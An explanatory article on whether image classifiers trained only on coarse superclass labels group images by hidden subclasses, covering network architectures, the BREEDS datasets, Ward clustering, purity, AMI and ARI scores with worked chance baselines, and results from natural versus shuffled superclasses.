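# Do Image Classifiers Group Images by Subclasses They Were Never Taught?

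## What does it mean for a network to group images by a subclass it was never taught?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list chosen by people, such as "dog", "boat" or "bird". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of a sequence of layers. Each layer turns one array of numbers into another, using weights that are adjusted during training on labelled examples. If people label every beagle, poodle and dalmatian "dog", the labels give the network no information about breed. The trained network may still place the breeds in different regions of its internal representation. The broad category the network learns to predict is called a superclass, and a finer category within it, known to the experimenter but not given to the network, is called a subclass.

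*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) gives a simple demonstration using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers merged the classes in pairs, so that airplanes shared a label with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five new labels. A clustering algorithm with no access to the original labels then divided each of the five groups in two. A simple classifier fitted to the ten reconstructed labels reached over 93% accuracy on new images, about what the same kind of network achieves when trained on the ten real labels. However, the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to look for, and classes such as airplanes and dogs look much less alike than subclasses such as beagles and other dogs.

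### From pixels to an embedding

Most experiments on this question use convolutional networks, whose basic component is the filter, a small block of weights that slides across the image and computes one weighted sum at each position. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), describes a filter 5 pixels high and 5 wide that covers 3 colour values per pixel, so it combines 75 numbers into one. Sliding it over a 32×32 image produces a 28×28 map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Six filters produce six maps, so each position on the grid has six numbers instead of three colour values. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps. Between some layers the network also pools, replacing each small neighbourhood with its largest or average value, which shrinks the grid.

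*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a network that takes an image of 224×224 pixels. The first layer's 64 filters move two pixels at a time and produce a 112×112 grid, which pooling reduces to 56×56. Four long stages of filters then shrink the grid from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, while the count of numbers at each position grows from 256 to 2,048. Averaging over the 49 positions gives a single list of 2,048 numbers, which is the output of the penultimate layer, the one just before the final linear classifier. The classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers as the score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities.

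Later layers respond to larger and more specific features than earlier ones. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced strong responses in an eight-layer network back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and edge-colour combinations, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. The network had trained on a thousand classes that included many dog breeds, so its responses to dog faces are not evidence about categories a network was never taught.

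An embedding is the list of numbers that a given layer produces for one image. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in space, so the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 turns each image into a point in 2,048 dimensions. The distance between two embeddings a and b is the straight-line distance, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². If two images have nearby embeddings at the penultimate layer, the final classifier gives them similar scores.

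Three families of network recur in the experiments:

- ResNets contain shortcut connections, so that each block of layers adds a correction to its input, y = F(x) + x, and need not compute its output afresh. This made much deeper networks trainable; He and colleagues went up to 152 layers on ImageNet, the image collection described below.
- VGG networks, from Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, stack plain 3×3 filters and end in three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The penultimate embedding has 4,096 numbers.
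- Vision Transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, cut the image into square patches and use an operation called self-attention to combine information from all patches at once. An extra vector, the class token, accumulates a summary that serves as the image's embedding. The design has less built-in knowledge of how images are laid out than a convolutional network has.

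Li and colleagues say that transformers took over computer vision in 2021. Studies of subclass clustering have still mostly used ResNets and VGG networks.

### Where the hidden subclasses come from

To check whether a network has separated the breeds, an experimenter needs photographs labelled by breed, which ImageNet supplies. Its makers introduced it in 2009 with over 3 million labelled images in more than 5,000 categories, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Its categories come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy from general to specific. In most papers, "ImageNet" means the subset used for the annual challenge, which has 1,000 classes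 and over a million training images. No class in that subset is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so "dog" and "beagle" cannot both be classes. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, count 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes.

Merging existing classes therefore yields a superclass whose subclass labels are already known. WordNet is an awkward guide to which classes to merge because it organises concepts by meaning, not appearance. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, point out that it groups "umbrella" and "roof" together as coverings, and that its branch for dogs is 25 times the size of its branch for cats. They rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that classes under the same heading share visual features and headings at the same level are about equally specific. One of the resulting datasets, Living-17, has 17 superclasses such as "ape" and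 "bear", each with four subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier trained on some dog breeds recognises other breeds as dogs, but their datasets suit the clustering question just as well.

A superclass whose subclasses resemble one another is called a natural superclass, while one like the airplane-and-dog pairing in CIFAR-10 is called a mixed superclass. Both terms describe how labels relate to each other, and "subclass" is also a relative term. The thesis *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that a single class in a standard dataset often already contains several groups of similar-looking images. For example, a beagle class might divide into puppies and adults, or into photos taken on lawns and in living rooms, without any labels for these groups.

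### The experiment

The basic experiment has four steps.

1. Train a network on superclass labels only.
2. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change, and record its embeddings of a set of images.
3. Take the images of one superclass at a time and run a clustering algorithm on their embeddings, without any labels.
4. Compare the clusters with the subclass labels withheld until now.

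Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, ran this test on three BREEDS datasets, with four subclasses in every superclass. They recorded the network's embeddings of images it had not trained on, then grouped them with an algorithm that starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least increases the spread within clusters. They scored the result by purity, the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster, and by a second measure that corrects for chance.

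Clustering images within one superclass at a time matters because a network trained to tell dogs from boats will separate the two, and clustering all the images together would give it credit for that. Within the dog superclass, every image has the same training label, so the labels cannot explain any division.

The first three steps don't need subclass labels, so they also work on data without them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) applies them to such data and uses the clusters in place of the missing labels.

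### Three tests that can disagree

Clustering is one of several ways to look for subclasses in an embedding. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels on the frozen embeddings of one layer. A probe trained with breed labels tests whether a flat boundary divides the breeds. A nearest-neighbour test finds the closest other embedding to each image's embedding and checks whether the two images share a breed. Clustering has to find the division between breeds without any labelled examples.

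A two-dimensional example shows how the three can differ. Suppose the embeddings of 600 dogs are spread evenly over a rectangle 2 units wide and 6 units high. All 300 beagles lie in the left half and all 300 poodles in the right half, with no gap between them. The vertical direction might reflect something unrelated to breed, such as how much of the picture the dog fills.

A linear probe scores 100%, because the vertical line down the middle separates the breeds perfectly. The nearest-neighbour test does almost as well, since only dogs very close to that line can have a neighbour of the other breed, and at this density they make up about 2% of the dogs. A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means, set to return two groups, does no better than a random split. It divides the data into the two most compact groups, which for a tall rectangle means cutting it across at half height, so each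 cluster contains 150 beagles and 150 poodles. It returns two groups only because of that setting, as there is no gap anywhere in the data.

If we now slide all the poodles four units to the right, the centres of the two breeds are 5 units apart, while the centres of the upper and lower halves are still only 3 apart. The most compact division therefore runs between the breeds, and the clusters, which were useless for separating the breeds before, now match them exactly. The probe's score was already perfect, so it doesn't change.

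So neither a good probe score nor a good nearest-neighbour score shows that the subclasses form clusters. In an early study, *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) trained AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, on 127 coarse classes that they built from the WordNet tree. They then tested whether an image's nearest neighbours belonged to the same fine class, for fine classes absent from the training labels. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the fine classes directly. In their examples, some of the images nearest to a macaque and a giant schnauzer were of the right species or breed, even though the network had never had a label for it. This is good evidence that similar animals end up near each other, but not that they form clusters, because the rectangle of beagles and poodles would pass the same test.

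Probes and clustering also disagree in real networks. Nguyen and Kornblith fitted probes and ran clustering on the same layers of a ResNet-50 and found that the layers with the best probe accuracy did not always give the best clusters.

Probes are also limited as evidence about training, because some of what they find was already easy to extract from the images. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a network for handwritten digits before training it, the network's random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

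### Why the answer is not obvious

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a picture of a beagle labelled "dog", the usual loss is −log p(dog), where p(dog) is the probability that the network assigns to the superclass "dog". This formula doesn't include the breed, so it doesn't reward the network for separating beagles from poodles.

The loss doesn't directly penalise the separation either. The final classifier computes its scores as s = Wh + b, where h is the penultimate embedding, b is a list of constants, and W has one row of weights per superclass. With a ResNet-50 and the 17 superclasses of Living-17, W has 17 rows, so the scores depend on at most 17 independent directions in the 2,048-dimensional embedding space. An embedding can move any distance along the other 2,031 or more directions without changing any of the scores. Beagles and poodles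 could be far apart or in the same place along one of these directions, and the loss would be the same.

Whether a network groups images by subclass depends on the images and on the training process. Late in training, the embeddings of training images that share a label tend to shrink towards a single point, which works against subclass groups. This tendency is called neural collapse. But the network also has to identify the superclass from visible features, and those may differ by breed. Nguyen and Kornblith describe two strategies the network could use. It could rely on features that all the subclasses share, such as fur and a muzzle for dogs, which would do little to separate the breeds. Or it could develop different features for each subclass and combine them at the end. The second strategy is likelier for a superclass of airplanes and dogs, which share few features.

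Training constrains earlier layers even less. Alain and Bengio note that the loss acts directly only on the last layer, and that any neat separation of classes in earlier layers is a by-product. They also point out that no layer can add information about the image. Whatever distinguishes a beagle from a poodle is already in the pixels, and each layer either preserves it or discards some of it. But a layer can rearrange the information so that a simple method can find it. When clustering recovers breeds from a late layer, the network has kept the differences between them and made those differences large relative to others, such as pose or lighting.

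Recent work suggests that training on even very coarse labels substantially changes how a network arranges its embeddings. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on as few as eight broad classes, which they made by splitting ImageNet three times along the main axes of variation in another network's embeddings. When they plotted the eight-class network's embeddings of 1,854 kinds of object, animals, food and vehicles fell into distinct regions, though none of these was a training label. The embeddings of a network trained on the usual 1,000 classes were more diffuse. The eight classes probably already reflected some of these distinctions, since they came from a network that had learned a great deal about images. Animals and vehicles also differ much more than two breeds of dog do. Mehta and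 Bonner compared embeddings using plots and correlation with human similarity judgments, and did not score clusters against withheld labels.

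## How is subclass clustering measured, and what score would chance give?

A plot can suggest that beagles and poodles occupy separate regions of an embedding, but comparing two layers or two networks requires a numerical score. Nguyen and Kornblith's protocol for computing one specifies which photographs to use, how to cluster them, and how to compare the clusters with the withheld subclass labels. Each of these choices affects the score.

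### The photographs

The photographs come from three BREEDS datasets, each with four subclasses in every superclass.

| Dataset | Superclasses | Subclasses | Training images (approx.) | Example of a superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| living-17 | 17 | 68 | 88,400 | bear: sloth bear, American black bear, polar bear, brown bear |
| nonliving-26 | 26 | 104 | 135,200 | boat: gondola, trimaran, catamaran, canoe |
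| entity-13 (modified) | 13 | 52 | 67,600 | mammal: the original 20 subclasses include Siamese cat, hippopotamus and beagle |

Santurkar and colleagues meant half of each superclass's subclasses for training and the other half for testing. Nguyen and Kornblith trained on all four subclasses in each superclass, because they were interested in subclasses that the network has seen but has no labels for. They also cut entity-13 from 20 subclasses per superclass to four, to match the other two sets.

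Another problem with taking superclasses from WordNet is that one entry can belong to several broader categories. Santurkar and colleagues point out that two superclasses Huh and colleagues took from WordNet, "covering" and "commodity", shared 49 ImageNet classes. One was "bow tie", so a photograph of a bow tie would have had two correct answers.

To repair the WordNet hierarchy, Santurkar and colleagues deleted abstract entries such as "covering" and attached the classes beneath them to other entries. They removed redundant levels, joining the children to the level above, and inserted extra levels to move down categories that sat too high. They also dropped some ImageNet classes that fitted nowhere. Every entry in the finished hierarchy has exactly one parent. As a check, they showed paid annotators photographs from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort new photographs into the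 same two groups. The annotators did better with the BREEDS superclasses than with comparable ones taken directly from WordNet.

The subclasses still vary a good deal in how much they resemble one another. The four bears differ mostly in colour and build, but "timepiece" in nonliving-26 consists of digital watches, stopwatches, digital clocks and parking meters, and a parking meter on a street is easy to tell from a watch on a wrist. The superclasses in entity-13 are even broader. An average over superclasses can therefore hide large differences in difficulty.

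### How Ward linkage forms the clusters

Nguyen and Kornblith trained most of their networks for 400 passes through the training images, then recorded embeddings of ImageNet's validation images, which the networks had not seen. Each subclass is an ImageNet class with 50 validation images, so each superclass, made up of four subclasses, has 200.

Nguyen and Kornblith first divided every embedding by its length, so that each had length 1. The squared distance between two embeddings is then 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so clustering depends only on the direction of each embedding and not on how strongly the layer responds overall. They found that this scaling improved the clusters without changing the trends.

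The bottom-up merging described earlier is called agglomerative clustering, and it stops when the requested number of clusters remains. A linkage rule decides which two clusters to merge at each step. Ward linkage, which dates from 1963, picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between images and the centres of their clusters. If one cluster has a images and centre p, and another has b images and centre q, the added amount is

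cost = ab/(a + b) × ‖p − q‖².

Suppose four images lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 5 and 7. The algorithm first merges the images at 0 and 1, because this gives the smallest increase in the total squared distance between images and their cluster centres, ½ × 1² = 0.5. It next merges 5 and 7, which adds ½ × 2² = 2. Joining the two pairs, whose centres are at 0.5 and 6, would add 1 × 5.5² = 30.25. Stopping at two clusters gives {0, 1} and {5, 7}. The algorithm never undoes a merger, so a poor early merger persists to the end.

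The factor ab/(a + b) grows with cluster size, and is 25 times as large for two clusters of 25 images as for two single images. This makes Ward linkage less likely to merge large clusters, so it tends to produce clusters of fairly even size. Single linkage has no such factor. It joins the two clusters that contain the closest pair of images, so one cluster can keep growing by absorbing its nearest neighbour. In scikit-learn's *Various Agglomerative Clustering on a 2D embedding of digits*, an example from the Python library that Nguyen and Kornblith used, single linkage puts most of the handwritten digits into one very large cluster, and most of the other clusters consist of stray points at the edges.

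Independent evidence supports choosing Ward linkage. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, applied several clustering algorithms to embeddings of 26 image datasets. Agglomerative clustering did best, by a small margin, when they supplied the true number of clusters, and Ward was the best linkage for networks trained with labels. Ward also gives the same answer every time, whereas k-means starts from randomly chosen centres and can produce different clusters on each run. However, Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that common software packages implement Ward differently, and some use a different expression for the merging criterion.

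Lowe and colleagues also found that most algorithms worked much better after UMAP, a method designed to compress embeddings into fewer dimensions while keeping neighbours together. Nguyen and Kornblith clustered the full embeddings and leave open whether another technique would do significantly better. A low score under their protocol could partly reflect the algorithm, so it does not necessarily mean that the subclasses overlap completely.

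### Purity, AMI and ARI

The next step is to compare the clusters with the true subclasses. Suppose a superclass has 200 images in four subclasses of 50, and the algorithm returns four clusters of 50. Each cluster contains 20 images of one subclass, a different one each time, and 10 of each of the others:

| | Subclass 1 | Subclass 2 | Subclass 3 | Subclass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
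| Cluster B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Cluster C | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Cluster D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the formulas below, N is the number of images, nₖⱼ is the number of images from subclass j in cluster k, aₖ is the size of cluster k and bⱼ is the size of subclass j.

**Purity** labels every cluster with its most common subclass and measures how many images that labelling gets right:

purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ.

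Purity here is (20 + 20 + 20 + 20)/200 = 0.40. Nguyen and Kornblith describe purity as ranging from 0 to 1, but with four equal subclasses it cannot fall below 0.25, because the most common subclass in a cluster always makes up at least a quarter of that cluster.

**Adjusted mutual information (AMI)** starts from the mutual information, which measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its subclass:

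MI = Σₖ Σⱼ (nₖⱼ/N) ln(N nₖⱼ / (aₖ bⱼ)).

A cell of the table adds to MI if it holds more images than expected from cluster and subclass sizes alone, and subtracts from it if it holds fewer. In the example, the expected count is 50 × 50/200 = 12.5 images per cell. The four cells with 20 images together contribute 0.188 and the twelve cells with 10 images contribute −0.134, so MI is 0.054.

Even random clusters have some mutual information with the subclasses, because random counts are never perfectly even. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, derived the average amount by considering every way of reassigning the images that keeps all the cluster and subclass sizes fixed. Under that rule the chance that a cell holds exactly n images is

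P(n) = C(aₖ, n) C(N − aₖ, bⱼ − n) / C(N, bⱼ),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Putting n in place of nₖⱼ in the formula for MI and averaging each cell's term with these probabilities gives the expected value, E[MI]. For the example it is about 0.023. AMI subtracts this amount and rescales the result so that perfect agreement scores 1:

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½[H(clusters) + H(subclasses)] − E[MI]).

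H is the entropy of a grouping, which for the clusters is −Σₖ (aₖ/N) ln(aₖ/N). Entropy is higher when there are more groups and their sizes are more even. Four equal groups have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386, so the AMI of the example is (0.054 − 0.023)/(1.386 − 0.023), or about 0.02.

**The adjusted Rand index (ARI)** counts pairs of images. Let S be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a subclass, A the number that share a cluster, and B the number that share a subclass. If the grouping were random, S would average E = AB/C(N, 2), so

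ARI = (S − E) / (½(A + B) − E).

In the example, A and B are both 4 × C(50, 2) = 4,900, and the 200 images form 19,900 pairs, so E is about 1,207. S is 4 × C(20, 2) + 12 × C(10, 2) = 1,300, only about 93 more than chance would give. The ARI is therefore 93/3,693, or about 0.025.

The same clusters can have a purity of 0.40 and an AMI of 0.02. The purity looks respectable because even random clusters score well above 0 on that measure. Both adjusted scores average 0 for random clusters and can be slightly negative, as documented for AMI in scikit-learn's *adjusted_mutual_info_score*.

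Nguyen and Kornblith use purity and AMI to measure agreement with the true subclasses, and find similar trends with both. They use ARI to compare the clusters from two training runs of the same network. Lowe and colleagues prefer AMI to ARI because AMI works better when the true classes differ in size, but the subclasses in BREEDS are all the same size.

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, object that AMI averages over all reassignments that keep the group sizes fixed, most of which look nothing like the output of a sensible algorithm. In their tests on networks of linked nodes, AMI mostly agreed with the measure they recommend, but it tended to overstate agreement when there was little or none. This is a reason for caution about AMI values only slightly above 0.

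### How far above chance are real scores?

To choose an algorithm, Nguyen and Kornblith compared five clustering methods on penultimate embeddings from VGG-16, the plain convolutional network described earlier. They had not yet scaled the embeddings to length 1. The purities were:

| Method | entity-13 | living-17 | nonliving-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| Ward linkage | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
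| Complete linkage | 0.337 | 0.340 | 0.344 |
| Average linkage | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.303 |
| Single linkage | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.266 |

Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters as the largest distance between an image in one and an image in the other, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs. Ward linkage and k-means score almost the same, differing by at most 0.006, or about one photograph in 200.

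The table includes neither a chance level nor the number of clusters. The estimates below are not Nguyen and Kornblith's, but they depend only on the group sizes.

Suppose four clusters are filled at random with 50 images each. A cluster will contain 12.5 images of each subclass on average, but purity counts only the most common subclass in the cluster, which will have about 15.7 images on average. The expected purity is therefore 15.7/50, or about 0.31. Now suppose one cluster holds 197 images and the other three hold one each. The three single images cannot come from all four subclasses, so at least one subclass has all 50 of its images in the large cluster. The purity is (50 + 1 + 1 + 1)/200 = 0.265, whichever three images are on their own.

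The second figure helps identify the missing number of clusters. Single linkage tends to produce one giant cluster and leave a single image in each of the others, and its purities in the table are 0.266 to 0.269. With eight clusters in this pattern, purity would be at least 0.28, and with 40 it would be at least 0.40. The single-linkage results therefore suggest, but do not prove, that Nguyen and Kornblith used four clusters per superclass.

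If so, Ward linkage should be compared with a chance purity of about 0.31, since its clusters are fairly even in size. At its purities of 0.364 to 0.377, the majority labels are correct for 73 to 75 of every 200 photographs, compared with about 63 for random clusters. That is 7% to 9% of the way from chance to perfect recovery. If each cluster's remaining images were divided evenly among the other subclasses, as in the worked example, the AMI would be about 0.01.

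An excess of 0.05 over chance is small, but much too large to be luck. For a single superclass, the purity of four random clusters has a standard deviation of roughly 0.015, and averaging over 13 or more superclasses reduces it to about 0.004. The embeddings therefore contain a little information that distinguishes the subclasses and affects the clusters.

Purity has to be compared with the chance level for clusters of the same sizes. On nonliving-26, random clusters of equal size would score 0.31, but average linkage often produces very uneven clusters, for which the chance level is somewhere between 0.265 and 0.31. Its purity of 0.303 therefore doesn't show that it did worse than chance. AMI avoids this problem because its chance level is calculated from the actual cluster sizes.

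Beating chance also doesn't show that training created the structure. Random clusters are the right comparison for embeddings that contain no information about the subclasses, but even raw pixels contain some, such as the white backgrounds common in photographs of polar bears. To isolate the effect of training, a study also needs scores for raw pixels or an untrained network. Lowe and colleagues tested both and found negligible clustering performance, but they clustered whole datasets rather than the images within one superclass.

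The nonliving-26 results are another reason to interpret the table cautiously. VGG-16 networks trained on that dataset predicted the correct superclass for only 53.4% of images, compared with 83.1% on living-17 and 86.3% on entity-13, yet nonliving-26 has slightly higher Ward purity than the other two datasets.

These low purities apply to raw embeddings from one layer of one architecture, trained on natural superclasses. Scores are much higher for mixed superclasses, and VGG-16 separates subclasses better at another layer than at the penultimate one.

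### How the number of clusters changes the score

In the main experiments, Nguyen and Kornblith set the number of clusters to between 1 and 10 times the number of subclasses. A superclass of 200 photographs with four subclasses therefore gets between 4 and 40 clusters. They allow extra clusters because a subclass may itself contain groups, such as beagle puppies and adults. An algorithm limited to four clusters might put the puppies in their own cluster and combine two other breeds.

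Splitting a cluster can also raise purity but never lower it. Each part gets its own majority label, and together these labels are right at least as often as the single label was. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives the extreme case, in which every item has its own cluster and purity is 1.

The table below gives the size of the effect for the same 200 images. The second column is the expected purity of random clusters of equal size. The last three columns describe clusters that each contain a single subclass, but with every subclass divided equally among several clusters.

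| Number of clusters | Purity of random clusters | Purity if perfect but split | AMI if perfect but split | ARI if perfect but split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Purity is hard to interpret without the number of clusters, because a score of 0.49 would be well above chance with four clusters but exactly at chance with 40.

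Correcting for chance solves this problem for random clusterings. Vinh and colleagues generated 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters and compared them with a fixed "true" grouping. The unadjusted scores rose with the number of clusters, so a random division into seven groups would tend to score higher than one into three. The corrected measures, AMI and ARI, stayed close to zero for every number of clusters.

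However, the adjusted scores penalise clusters that are accurate but finer than the labels. With 40 perfect clusters, AMI falls to 0.47 because its denominator includes the entropy of the clusters, which is much higher for 40 groups than for four. Jerdee and colleagues argue that when one grouping is the known truth, the score should be divided by a quantity that depends only on the truth. Applying that change to AMI would raise the score to about 0.75. It would still be below 1 because 40 small clusters share a good deal of information with the subclasses by chance, and AMI subtracts that amount. Since version 0.22, scikit-learn has by default used the average of the cluster and label entropies in the denominator. Earlier versions used the larger of the two, which penalises extra clusters more heavily.

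Clustering cannot recover every subclass when there are fewer clusters than subclasses. For example, with two clusters and four subclasses of equal size, purity cannot exceed 0.50, however well separated the subclasses are.

BREEDS experiments have a known number of subclasses, four, but someone searching a real dataset for unlabelled subgroups doesn't know how many there are and has no withheld labels for calculating purity, AMI or ARI. A common substitute is the silhouette score, which needs only the embeddings. An image's silhouette is (e − d)/max(d, e), where d is its average distance to the other images in its cluster and e is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is close to 1 when the image's cluster is compact and far from the rest. The researcher tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette.

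Lowe and colleagues found that silhouette and AMI were strongly correlated across their networks and datasets, especially after UMAP. They recommend using the silhouette to choose where agglomerative clustering should stop. They also warn that it does not reliably predict AMI for untrained networks, and advise checking it against a small labelled sample when using it to predict performance on unlabelled data. A high silhouette shows only that the clusters are compact and separate. For the rectangle of beagles and poodles described earlier, it would be higher for the useless cut across the middle than for the cut between the breeds.

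Wrong estimates of the number of classes can lower accuracy. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) describes a system that receives unlabelled images in batches and must recognise familiar classes and discover new ones. When the system had to estimate the number of new classes with the silhouette score, its average accuracy fell by about 5.66 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

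That kind of system starts with labels for some of the classes, which guide how finely it divides the rest. The survey *Category Discovery* (2025) tested one estimation method that also asks a person whether two images belong to the same class, for as few as 0.1% of the possible pairs on fine-grained datasets. A researcher looking for hidden subclasses usually has no subclass labels, so the data don't determine whether "dog" should be divided into four groups or forty.

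## Which subclasses form clusters in the penultimate layer?

The earliest evidence is about nearest neighbours rather than clusters. In 2016, Huh and colleagues trained an AlexNet on 127 coarse classes. On their nearest-neighbour test, which they called induction accuracy, it scored only about 15% lower than an AlexNet trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Only 62 of the 127 labels were coarse. They covered 935 ImageNet classes, about 15 each, while the other 65 labels were original ImageNet classes. These 65 unmerged classes don't inflate the result, because Huh and colleagues tested only classes absent from training.

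A useful baseline for such a score is a network that has learned the coarse labels perfectly and nothing finer. An image's nearest neighbours would then always come from the right superclass, but from a random subclass within it. In a superclass with m subclasses, they would come from the right subclass 1/m of the time, so the accuracies for its m subclasses would add up to 1. The average accuracy over all subclasses, which we can call the labels-only score, is therefore the number of superclasses divided by the number of subclasses. For this test it is 62/935, or 6.6%. Huh and colleagues give the actual accuracies only in a chart, but a network that scored 6.6% would have trailed the fully trained AlexNet by much more than 15%.

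Their text names the penultimate layer, but a caption names the output layer, so it is not entirely clear which one they used. Also, subclasses don't necessarily form clusters just because images have nearest neighbours of the same subclass, as the example of the rectangle of beagles and poodles showed.

Huh and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training a network on fine classes and testing how well it represented coarse ones. It represented mammals better than home appliances, which look less alike. Later experiments tested whether visual similarity also matters when the training labels are coarse and the hidden classes are fine.

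### Natural and shuffled superclasses

Nguyen and Kornblith tested this by changing which subclasses share a label. They randomly assigned the 52 subclasses of entity-13 to 13 superclasses of four, keeping the same photographs, and trained new networks on this version, which they call entity-13-shuffled. An original superclass contains, say, four kinds of bird, while a shuffled one might contain a bird, an armchair, a truck and a vegetable. Two subclasses under the same shuffled label have a 3 in 51 chance of coming from the same original superclass, so only four or five of the 78 such pairs are likely to be related.

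They then clustered the images within each superclass and calculated AMI at many layers of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50. AMI was low but above zero throughout both networks with natural superclasses. It was much higher with shuffled superclasses, and the gain tended to be largest near the end of the network. Nguyen and Kornblith plot these results as curves, without stating the values.

Repeating the experiment on living-17 gave the same pattern, which is informative because that dataset contains only animals. A shuffled superclass might combine a parrot, a crab, a wolf and a beetle. These have more in common than a bird and an armchair, but they still separate much better than four kinds of bear or four breeds of dog.

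Better clusters did not come from better classifiers. Shuffling made the superclasses harder to predict for all three architectures that Nguyen and Kornblith tested:

| Network | Superclass accuracy, entity-13 | Superclass accuracy, entity-13-shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% |
| Vision Transformer (ViT-B/32) | 81.3% | 72.6% |

However, shuffling changes both the labels the network trains on and what the clustering algorithm has to separate. Telling a bird from an armchair is easier than telling one bird from another, whatever network produces the embeddings, so some of the rise in AMI would probably appear even if training on shuffled labels had no effect on the network.

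One way to measure that part would be to cluster the shuffled groups with a network trained on neither set of labels, such as an untrained network or one trained without labels. A network trained on the natural superclasses would be a poor control because it has already learned to distinguish birds from furniture, which would be enough to separate most of the shuffled groups.

Two of Nguyen and Kornblith's observations suggest that training on shuffled labels does contribute to the gain. First, the gain grows towards the end of the network, where the labels have most influence. Second, in VGG-16, AMI on the shuffled data barely changed in most layers after the first quarter of training, but kept rising in the fully connected layers near the output. If the images were simply easy to sort, there would be no obvious reason for AMI to keep rising in the late layers after it had levelled off in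 the earlier ones. Neither observation shows how much of the gain comes from training.

### The same comparison on CIFAR-100

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are officially grouped into 20 superclasses of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the official superclasses and another on 20 superclasses made by merging classes at random.

With the official superclasses, some subclasses separated and others did not. In one superclass of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from the other three subclasses (buses, pickup trucks and trains). Crabs and lobsters were mixed in the superclass of non-insect invertebrates, while the other three subclasses were more distinct. With random superclasses, the subclasses were much better separated in all the examples that Yang and colleagues show.

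These results show that some subclasses of a natural superclass can separate more clearly than others. Within the "vehicle" superclass, bicycles look much more like motorcycles than like trains, and the embeddings reflected this. An average score over the whole superclass would hide the difference. For example, an algorithm that isolated trains perfectly but divided bicycles and motorcycles at random would get a middling score.

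The evidence is weaker than Nguyen and Kornblith's in one respect, because Yang and colleagues judged separation by eye from t-SNE plots and did not calculate a clustering score for CIFAR-100. t-SNE arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay together, but it does not reliably preserve distances between groups and can make a modest gap look wide. As in the BREEDS experiment, random merging also complicates the comparison, because it groups subclasses that are less alike and so easier to separate.

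Still, both studies found that subclasses that look different from one another separate more clearly than subclasses that look alike, even though the studies used different photographs, superclasses and ways of judging separation.

### One set of features or several?

Nguyen and Kornblith explain their result with the two strategies described earlier, shared features and separate features for each subclass. Four kinds of bird share feathers, beaks and a general shape, so a few features can identify all of them. A bird, an armchair, a truck and a vegetable share almost nothing that distinguishes them from other objects, so recognising each one separately may be the simplest solution.

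This explanation fits the natural and shuffled versions of both BREEDS datasets. It also fits CIFAR-100 if the network can mix the two strategies. For example, the network could use wheels, handlebars and a thin frame to recognize both bicycles and motorcycles, but it would need separate features for trains. Allowing this mix makes the explanation harder to refute, because almost any pattern of separation would fit some combination of shared and separate features.

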